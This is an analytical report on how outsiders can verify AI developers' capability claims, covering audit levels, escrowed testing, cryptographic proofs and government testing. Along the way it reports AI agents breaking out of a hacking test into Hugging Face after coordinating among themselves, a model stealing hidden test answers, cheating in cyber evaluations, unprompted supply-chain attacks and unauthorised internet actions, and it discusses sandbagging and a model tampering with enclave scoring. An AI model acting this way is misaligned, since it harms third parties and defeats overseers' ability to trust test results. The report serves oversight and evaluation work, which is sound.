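Brundage and colleagues thought in January that AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They suggested that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. If they were right, no auditor could promise in 2026 to catch a developer determined to deceive. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from more demand for audits. But they were admitting the limits of their own work, which makes this judgement easier to believe.

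### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer says its secret model matches the best human experts in organic chemistry. To test this, an outside panel writes 200 new problems and gives them to the model and ten leading chemists, under the same time limit.

At AAL-1, the auditors send the problems over the internet and score the answers. If the answers are as good as the chemists', the auditors have good evidence that the developer has something that can solve such problems. As in the codebreaking test, they can't be sure that the answers came from one model without human help. The problems also pass through the developer's servers, and the model may later be trained on them, so the auditors shouldn't reuse them.

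An AAL-2 audit would catch the more ordinary kinds of exaggeration. If the developer ran 12 chemistry tests and announced only the model's three best results, the logs should show the other nine. Auditors could also search samples of the training data for questions from the published tests, though they would miss any copies outside those samples.

At AAL-3, the auditors could see every training run, count the failed attempts and find out when staff had intervened. They could then say with some confidence that this model did the work alone. AAL-4 would matter if the developer might have forged the records, as a government might suspect a foreign rival of doing.

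The developer might instead claim that none of its models has reached expert level in chemistry, which is harder to audit than a claim that one has. Even a thorough audit of one model can't establish this, because the company may be running a better model elsewhere. The auditors would need the compute accounting of AAL-3, and AAL-4 if they suspected forgery. They would also need to rule out sandbagging and poor elicitation.

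Brundage and colleagues designed the assurance levels for claims about safety and security. No level improves the chemistry test or helps markers judge answers they don't understand. Greater access protects against deception by the company, but not against mistakes that the company and its auditors share.

### Who chooses the harness

Control over the test procedure can matter as much as access to the model, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. When OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. These features control how much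 of a long session stays in the model's input, for example by replacing old moves with a summary.

The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, because the standard harness favours no provider. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do with good software around it, which is what matters to someone worried about its abilities. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" is true only of the 99.9% score. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, understates the model's contribution, since good context management presumably wouldn't have taken a weak model to 99.9%.

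Readers know about both scores because an outside body ran the test and published them. A developer testing a secret model by itself could try 20 harnesses and announce only the best result. An evaluator who insisted on a standard harness could miss a third of what the system can do. A fair procedure would report scores from both a standard harness and the developer's own. The developer would have to submit its harness before seeing the problems, so that it couldn't build in hints.

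### Who pays and who may publish

An evaluator with good access may still not be free to publish its findings. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential material, and said it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

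The investigation of the Hugging Face incident had similar limits. That July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

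The three investigators, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. METR had said in July that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and supplied the data. The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down.

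The investigators checked whether OpenAI had given them a biased selection of records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it added 1,196 records, some of them duplicates, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in their records for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. An auditor of a capability claim could similarly pick dated test runs at random from a computing log and ask for the result of each.

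The investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The copies made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. The investigators didn't notice the copies lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Auditors of a superintelligent system would probably face a worse version of this problem, since they might need a similarly capable system to read its records.

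OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except its general scope and terms, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. Wijk and colleagues also changed some emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. They admitted that some of their decisions took into account the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders in. They still stood by their conclusions and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where noted. The published findings were embarrassing enough to suggest that OpenAI didn't use its powers to hide bad news. If it had, readers would have had only the investigators' word about what was missing.

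METR takes no payment for assessing risk, according to its *Featured Research*, but it accepts access and free use of models from developers. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth in the six days. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can survive without a developer's money, but it still needs access, which a developer can withdraw at any time.

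A paid auditor depends on the client for both access and income. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the findings, but that an auditor may still be influenced by the hope of more work. Other professions start to worry about independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor would find it hard to stay below that limit because there are so few frontier developers to audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the company and that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also wanted the field to make progress by the end of 2026 towards payment schemes in which the audited company doesn't pay the auditor directly. At AAL-3, they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

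A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators working inside a developer shouldn't have other significant business with it. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Faculty, fell short of that standard. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture.

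### Evaluators inside the companies

Faculty's appointment followed a promise that Anthropic's Dario Amodei made on 12 September 2026 to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

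Under an agreement between Anthropic and METR announced on 15 October, six METR staff now have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, with about the same access as its own risk evaluators, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts went too far. The six can't share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

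These terms don't apply to every evaluator. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before, so readers have to check the terms of each report.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Much less of its promise survived in these, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, shows by quoting the terms:

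- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to look into whether models could secretly work against their developer. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward. OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than what METR had proposed.
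- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, and it can't publish results about models used only inside the company.
- Goodfire studies the models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the team and chooses which staff the team may speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms largely support the magazine's account. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said Altman had gone back on his promise. They have an obvious grievance, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, had seen the negotiations from inside. He said he had asked colleagues why they were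 still bargaining over access that Altman had already promised, and that nobody had a good answer.

The new arrangements are still an improvement on six days of access to selected records. METR and Redwood staff also spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and reported in October that they had found new weaknesses. But OpenAI's four assessments concern whether its models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, and none is designed to measure how capable the models are.

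METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to a test of capability, because one section covers how far AI could automate AI research. METR published its review of that section of the August report on 5 November. For its review of the equivalent section of the February report, METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, so that readers know which ones they can't check themselves.

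### What the rules require

Most new rules on outside audits cover safety, so a developer could comply with them without any outsider checking its claims about capability. The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. The signatories promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They also promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but that promise covers their safety practices. OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessments of "our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could therefore keep the accord by measuring its models' capabilities itself and having outsiders examine only its safeguards. The accord's two dates are 31 December 2026 and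 31 January 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the companies have complied.

State legislation has a similar emphasis. Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits of large developers' safety practices. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed private bodies to certify whether developers had sufficiently reduced their systems' risks. AB 1405's original text would have required auditors to enrol with the state, which could help outsiders judge an auditor's independence, whatever the subject of the audit. But none of the three appears to require a developer to prove that its model is as capable as it claims.

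The EU's code of practice goes further. Developers that sign it accept outside evaluation of what their models can do, at least where a capability could cause large-scale harm. Evaluators would therefore have reason to test a signatory's claim that its model could break into well-defended networks, but much less reason to test a claim that it was the world's best organic chemist, unless its chemistry could help someone make a weapon. A developer that wants people to believe a broader claim of superintelligence would have to invite auditors voluntarily and let them publish the result even if the model failed.

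## Escrowed testing: running secret tests on a secret model

A developer that invites outsiders to test a secret model has to agree with them on where to run the test. The developer's staff can read the questions if the test runs on the developer's servers, and the evaluators could copy the model if it runs on theirs. In escrowed testing, the two sides give the model and the questions to a neutral party or a sealed machine, which releases only the results they have agreed to release.

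### What each side wants to hide

Each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this the mutual privacy problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. The developer's most valuable secret is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Leading models cost tens of millions of dollars to train when the paper was written, and anyone who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards.

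Evaluators have to hide their questions because a developer could train the model on them, deliberately or by accident. Some questions are also dangerous, such as a hacking test built around a real flaw. Evaluators may want to hide their methods too. Volkswagen knew how the American emissions test was run, so it could write software that recognised the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The cars' emission controls worked fully only during the test. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer wouldn't even need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

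Developers' secrets are currently much better protected than evaluators'. Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers and rely on a promise that nobody keeps a copy. The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles didn't trust such a promise with their fully private questions, so they tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set, accepting that it might leak. Evaluators can't easily insist on better terms, because the testing is voluntary and the developer can withdraw.

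### The procedure

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working escrow at the University of Cambridge. It runs in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner can't look into. A full procedure based largely on their design has six steps:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights before it learns anything about the questions, so it can't substitute another model later.
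2. The two sides agree how to score the answers and what may leave the enclave, for example one percentage. They also fix the harness, the number of attempts and the computing budget.
3. The enclave creates an encryption key and sends both sides an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the program it is running. Each side checks this and then sends its files in a form that only this enclave can decrypt.
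4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed compartment that keeps the model and the test code away from the rest of the program.
5. The enclave signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.
6. The enclave shuts down and loses its copies, because it has no permanent storage. A human escrow agent would have to delete the files, or seal them in case of a dispute.

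Outsiders then know that a model with a particular hash scored, say, 71% on a test with its own hash. They can't tell whether the questions were any good, because hashes of easy and hard questions look alike. In the Cambridge design, a regulator and the auditor therefore agree on the questions beforehand, and outsiders have to trust the regulator's judgement.

### Who or what holds the secrets

The simplest arrangement is a human escrow agent, a firm or institute that both sides trust not to copy, leak or lose what they deposit. Software companies have used such agents for decades to hold source code. There seems to be no public case of an agent holding both a leading model's weights and a secret test. The test would run at full speed, so the main costs would be machines large enough to run the model and security good enough to protect it. The developer would also have to give up control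 of its most valuable asset, which is probably the main reason this hasn't happened.

A cleared test site relies on guards, searches, background checks and the threat of prosecution rather than one agent's reputation. Everyone has to trust the state that runs it, which may be acceptable to a domestic company but not to a rival state. For rival states, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre in *Verification for International AI Governance*, with hardware and software that both states have verified. They say states can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Nobody appears to have built such a site, so its cost is unknown.

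Secure enclaves require trust in the chip's maker, but the technology is ordinary. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use it to protect fingerprints and encryption keys. Among the cases found here, the largest public run of the whole escrow procedure is still the Cambridge one. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The model produced 1.84 tokens (fragments of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). Every 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much, mostly because Amazon's enclaves had no GPU. The same kind of processor without an enclave cost $2.61.

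Newer hardware removes nearly all of this penalty. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that Nvidia's GPUs with built-in protection slow an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter one hardly at all. Microsoft offers language models on protected machines, and Anthropic has announced research on the same approach in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. These projects protect weights and customers' data rather than secret tests, but they make it hard for a developer to refuse escrow on grounds of speed.

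### Proofs that need no trusted machine

A cryptographic proof of inference lets the developer run the model on its own machines. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, then attaches a proof to each answer showing that the committed model produced it from the given prompt. A checker has to trust only the mathematics and the checking software.

Until recently, these proofs were too slow to be practical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's alternative checks random parts of the computation and takes milliseconds, but its guarantees are weaker and each proof reveals some of the weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still reported that zero-knowledge methods made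 inference thousands of times slower. *Seal, Then Sample* (September 2026) reached a 70-billion-parameter model by proving only five of the computation's 163 parts. The five proofs took 21 minutes, and running the model in the form they required took more than 12 additional hours, although the text was at most eight tokens long.

Two systems from November are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a complete run of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of about six cents. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the runs. The proofs also leak information about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the whole model, so the method suits models that are already public.

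The largest demonstration found is Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights. Solberg reports that it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token, at roughly 111 tokens a second on one GPU. By default, each proof confirms only the one token that follows a passage of 1,024 tokens. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the same text. Solberg and Song both work on competing systems and take these figures from Anthropic. The start-up Attestable claims 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* found nothing public that outsiders could rerun.

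A proof of inference would show that a particular model, rather than hidden cryptographers, produced the answers in the codebreaking test. But it solves only half of the mutual privacy problem, because a developer that runs the model on its own machines sees every question. That doesn't matter for encryption keys, since the doubter can easily make new ones. A set of 200 expert chemistry problems, however, could be used only once. Evaluators couldn't send the developer questions that are dangerous to reveal, so for those they would need an enclave, a cleared site or a human agent.

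### How inspectors check a warhead they may not see

Arms-control inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. They want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the radiation measurements needed to confirm this would also reveal design secrets. One solution is an information barrier, a computer between the detector and the inspector that shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996, and Britain and Norway later built one together.

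The computer is the weak point. The inspector must worry that the host has fitted it with a hidden switch that always turns the light green, and the host that it is storing data, so each side wants to be the last to examine it.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to do without the computer. A beam of neutrons passes through the object into a grid of simple detectors, which the host has secretly preloaded with counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through at one spot and 1,200 at another. The host preloads those detectors with 2,000 and 3,800, and the others in the same way. Every detector then reads about 5,000 after the measurement, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. If the host has replaced part of the warhead and 3,600 neutrons get through at the first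 spot, that detector reads about 5,600. The inspector would notice, because chance moves a count of 5,000 by only about 71.

A dishonest host could preload the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. The inspector therefore also measures a reference warhead, perhaps one taken from a missile the inspector picked at random, and randomly assigns a set of detectors to each object. A host that has preloaded one set for a fake gets caught half the time, so after several repetitions cheating is very likely to be detected. Members of the same research group later demonstrated the idea on metal cubes instead of weapons.

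The method shows only that two objects match, so it depends on the reference object being genuine. Escrowed AI tests have the same weakness, because a matching hash shows that two models are identical but not that either is the one the developer made claims about. AI evaluators also need to know how capable a model is, which usually takes more than a pass-or-fail result.

### Where a sealed test can go wrong

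The developer may deposit one model and use another. If the developer sells access to the model, the Cambridge design addresses this by serving customers from an enclave that checks the model's hash against the one in the public log and won't start if they differ. If only the developer uses the model, inspectors could pick a running machine at random, as in the warhead method. Escrow can't help much when a developer denies having a strong system, and auditors would again need compute accounting to look for one.

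The two sides can more easily rule out a different harness or computing budget, because they can hash the settings along with the model. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's service already publishes which versions of the model, the surrounding software and the standing instructions it has approved.

The sealing method may change the model, however. To fit Llama into the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues had to compress it, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the full version scored 58.9% on a GPU. Proofs of inference can also require changing the model. Ordinary models use arithmetic whose rounding varies from machine to machine, so most proof systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's replacement for the Qwen model ranks a different next token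 first at 13.7% of positions, although it scores only 1.4 points lower on the same test. Song proposes checking random samples of the original arithmetic instead, but at the default settings a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass. A protected GPU can run the unmodified model, which is a strong reason to prefer it for measuring ability.

Repeated tests leak information, even if each releases only a score. The weights are safe from this because a score out of 1,000 carries about ten bits, while a 400-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter holds 1.6 trillion. The test questions are at greater risk, because a developer can submit many versions of a model and keep whichever scores best. If 100 versions would each get 70% of such questions right in the long run, the best of them will typically score about 78% on a 200-question test by luck. The remedy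 is to limit the number of runs, replace the questions regularly and have the enclave log every run automatically, so that the developer can't hide the lower scores.

Compromised hardware has only a partial remedy. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to recover keys that let them forge attestations from up-to-date Intel machines. According to noze, Nvidia's stated protection for its H100 chip doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. A developer that hosts the enclave in its own building has both physical access and a motive to tamper with it, so the machine should be kept somewhere that neither side can enter alone. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware. Fooling all the doubters would then require breaking every type of enclave, although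 breaking any one of them would be enough to steal the model or the questions.

The model may also interfere with the test. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and into a real company, and GPT-5.6 Sol found hidden answers in METR's tasks. In an enclave, the model shares a machine with the questions and the scoring program. If it altered the score, the enclave would sign the false result, because attestation shows only which program started, not whether anything tampered with it later. Scoring the answers on a separate machine that the model can't reach and showing it one question at a time would be safer. But a system better than people at finding software flaws might find one in any barrier they build.

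Secrecy makes such interference harder to notice. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol by examining what the model had done, but if an enclave releases only a percentage score, a stolen answer would count as correct. Somebody therefore has to read the transcripts. Cleared reviewers could do this inside the sealed site, or a second model could do it inside the enclave, if people trust that model.

Escrow can't prevent sandbagging, but it could make it less risky for developers to grant white-box access, which helps evaluators detect sandbagging. Inside an enclave, the evaluators' program could search the model's internal activity for signs that the model recognises the test, and release only how often those signs appeared. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early experiment with enclaves in which the evaluators still had to know the model's architecture, so the developer would have to reveal some secrets.

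### Long, open-ended work

Escrow works best with a fixed set of questions that a program can score. But many of the abilities that would make a system superintelligent show up only in projects that take weeks, use other software and have no answer key.

Proofs of inference are far from covering such projects. Sable has proved texts of up to 16,384 tokens and FlashProve passages of 1,024, while a model that works for days can produce millions. Neither system covers the other programs the model uses. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, and a proof that took 71 to 93 times as long would occupy the same machines for about nine to eleven months. Protected GPUs and cleared sites avoid this slowdown, so any sealed test of long work will have to rely on them.

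Tests are harder to seal when the system needs access to the outside world. Researchers look things up, order materials and ask colleagues, and any connection that allows this could also let in human help or leak a secret. Evaluators could include a frozen copy of the scientific literature in the sealed environment, which might be enough for mathematics and programming, but not for biology. They would still need someone to judge the results. A panel could read a sealed policy plan and publish only its verdict, but its members would be no better at recognising superhuman advice than they would be in an open test.

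Where a machine can check the result, a sealed project would supply the evidence that the Riemann proof lacked. Outsiders could list unsolved problems with formal statements in Lean. The developer would publish its model's hash, a lottery would pick ten problems, and the model would work on them for a month with no connection to anyone. Any proof checker could confirm a resulting proof. The seal would show that no mathematician had steered the work, and the log would show how much the work cost and how many problems the model had failed to solve. No developer seems to have tried this. A complete failure would be weak evidence, since the problems might be too hard, but one or two solutions would be far better evidence of the model's own ability than a proof accompanied by an employee's account of who did what.

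Sealed projects could also test abilities that nobody should demonstrate in public, such as breaking into well-defended networks. To test a claim that a system does this better than the best human teams, evaluators can build the target network inside the sealed site and let professional teams attack an identical copy. They can then publish who got in and how long it took without releasing any working attacks.

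## Government testing under secrecy

Several governments already test frontier models before release, although nobody seems to have built a sealed site that a developer and its doubters both trust. A government can run tests that no private evaluator could, but it can also keep the results secret, and the public then has to take its word for them.

### What only a state can do

Some test questions are state secrets. To test whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to recognise correct answers, many of which are classified in the United States. Similarly, the National Security Agency (NSA) knows how foreign spies break into networks and which defences stop them, so it can build more realistic hacking tests than someone who relies on published incidents.

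Governments also have guarded buildings and staff with security clearances, so they can handle dangerous versions of a model more safely. Developers frequently give US testers models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Specialists from other agencies can join these tests through the TRAINS Taskforce.

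Finally, a state can make access compulsory. President Biden used a limited version of this power in October 2023, when he ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The European Union now has a stronger power, but American and British testers depend on developers' consent.

### The American framework

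Trump signed an executive order on government testing on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after he refused to sign a very similar one because he feared it would stifle innovation. The rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the signed order set the limit at 30.

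The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure with four parts:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified way to measure a model's hacking abilities, and a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
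3. If the model does, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order rules out compulsory licensing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that officials might still use the review to win concessions from developers. It added that officials could widen or narrow the review without telling the public, because the threshold is classified.

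Even if the government announced that a model had reached the threshold, this would support only a small part of a superintelligence claim, because the threshold concerns hacking. A model that outperformed every living chemist and economist could still fall below it.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House would discuss it with companies but gave no details of its contents. Constantin (2026) noted in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

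Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results, or even say whether one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders know that the government reviewed GPT-6 Astra because Sam Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted it. He called the process "productive", but he could have said that whether Astra performed well or badly.

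Attempts to get the framework released have mostly failed. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over it under the Freedom of Information Act, a lawsuit that Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but on 30 October the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No public version seems to have appeared by early December.

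### A small agency that stopped publishing

The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and this autumn the administration renamed it again to add "Super Intelligence" to its name. The June order doesn't mention CAISI, but it requires the leading agencies to consult CAISI's parent institute. Davis Wright Tremaine expected CAISI to play a meaningful part because it has so much of the government's technical expertise.

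By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, and had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. But Tom's Hardware also reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the centre had no permanent legal standing. The administration had forced out the centre's director, Collin Burns, after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

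His successor resigned within months, and since then the head of the parent institute has also served as CAISI's acting director. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November, adds that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The three investigators of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of AI models in six days. At that rate, CAISI would spend its whole annual budget on models in five months.

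CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president might bring the centre more money and influence, but outsiders still can't use findings that CAISI doesn't publish.

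### What the British published

UK AISI relies on voluntary access too, but it regularly publishes its findings. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

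Each of these challenges tests one skill in isolation. A real attack on a company combines dozens of steps, so UK AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced a better result.

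Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. UK AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That improvement could be luck, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems, provided better evidence of progress. The first version never completed it, but the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts, so the first version's failure did not mark the limit of what Mythos could do.

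UK AISI limited its conclusions from the April results because the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but it couldn't say for sure how the model would do against well-defended ones. The results are good evidence that the model has a dangerous ability, but not that it surpasses the best human hackers, because no human team attempted the same attack under the same conditions.

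The second case concerns what a model does without being asked. UK AISI gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges, with OpenAI's filters for such requests turned off. The model's tool use was simulated, so it couldn't harm anyone. A supply-chain attack reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The difference is good evidence that Astra is more likely to attempt these attacks in this kind of test. It is weaker evidence that the attacks would work on real targets, because simulated ones may be easier to fool.

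OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to Astra. OpenAI described it as better aligned than Sol, although it conceded that evaluation awareness limits what its tests can show. In a simulation of 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both sets of results may be right, because a hard hacking challenge gives a model a strong reason to attack somebody and most coding tasks do not. But someone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have expected Astra to behave better than Sol in UK AISI's test, where it behaved much worse.

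UK AISI's post on Mythos Preview also leaves things out. It gives average scores and describes the method but, sensibly, includes no challenge, transcript or working attack. UK AISI also doesn't say in the post whether it checked the successful runs for cheating. Readers would want to know this because in July UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

UK AISI has tested models' chemical and biological abilities since at least 2024, but none of the posts listed in its *Updates on AISI's work*, up to 26 October 2026, announces such results for Mythos Preview. This omission is less visible but may matter more. UK AISI may not have run the tests, or it may have run them and kept the results private. A public list of the tests run on each model would show which is true without revealing dangerous details.

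UK AISI has published embarrassing findings about itself, which makes its other reports easier to believe. In July 2026 it compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them 122 times. It disclosed that in ten of those runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Some targeted real people and organisations. UK AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, but hadn't clearly told them how they could use that access. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. State testers therefore don't automatically handle dangerous models more safely than anyone else does.

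### Who tests first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The White House wanted to ensure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This concern is reasonable, because if a model can find flaws in federal computers, officials will want to fix them before anyone else, even a close ally, has the model.

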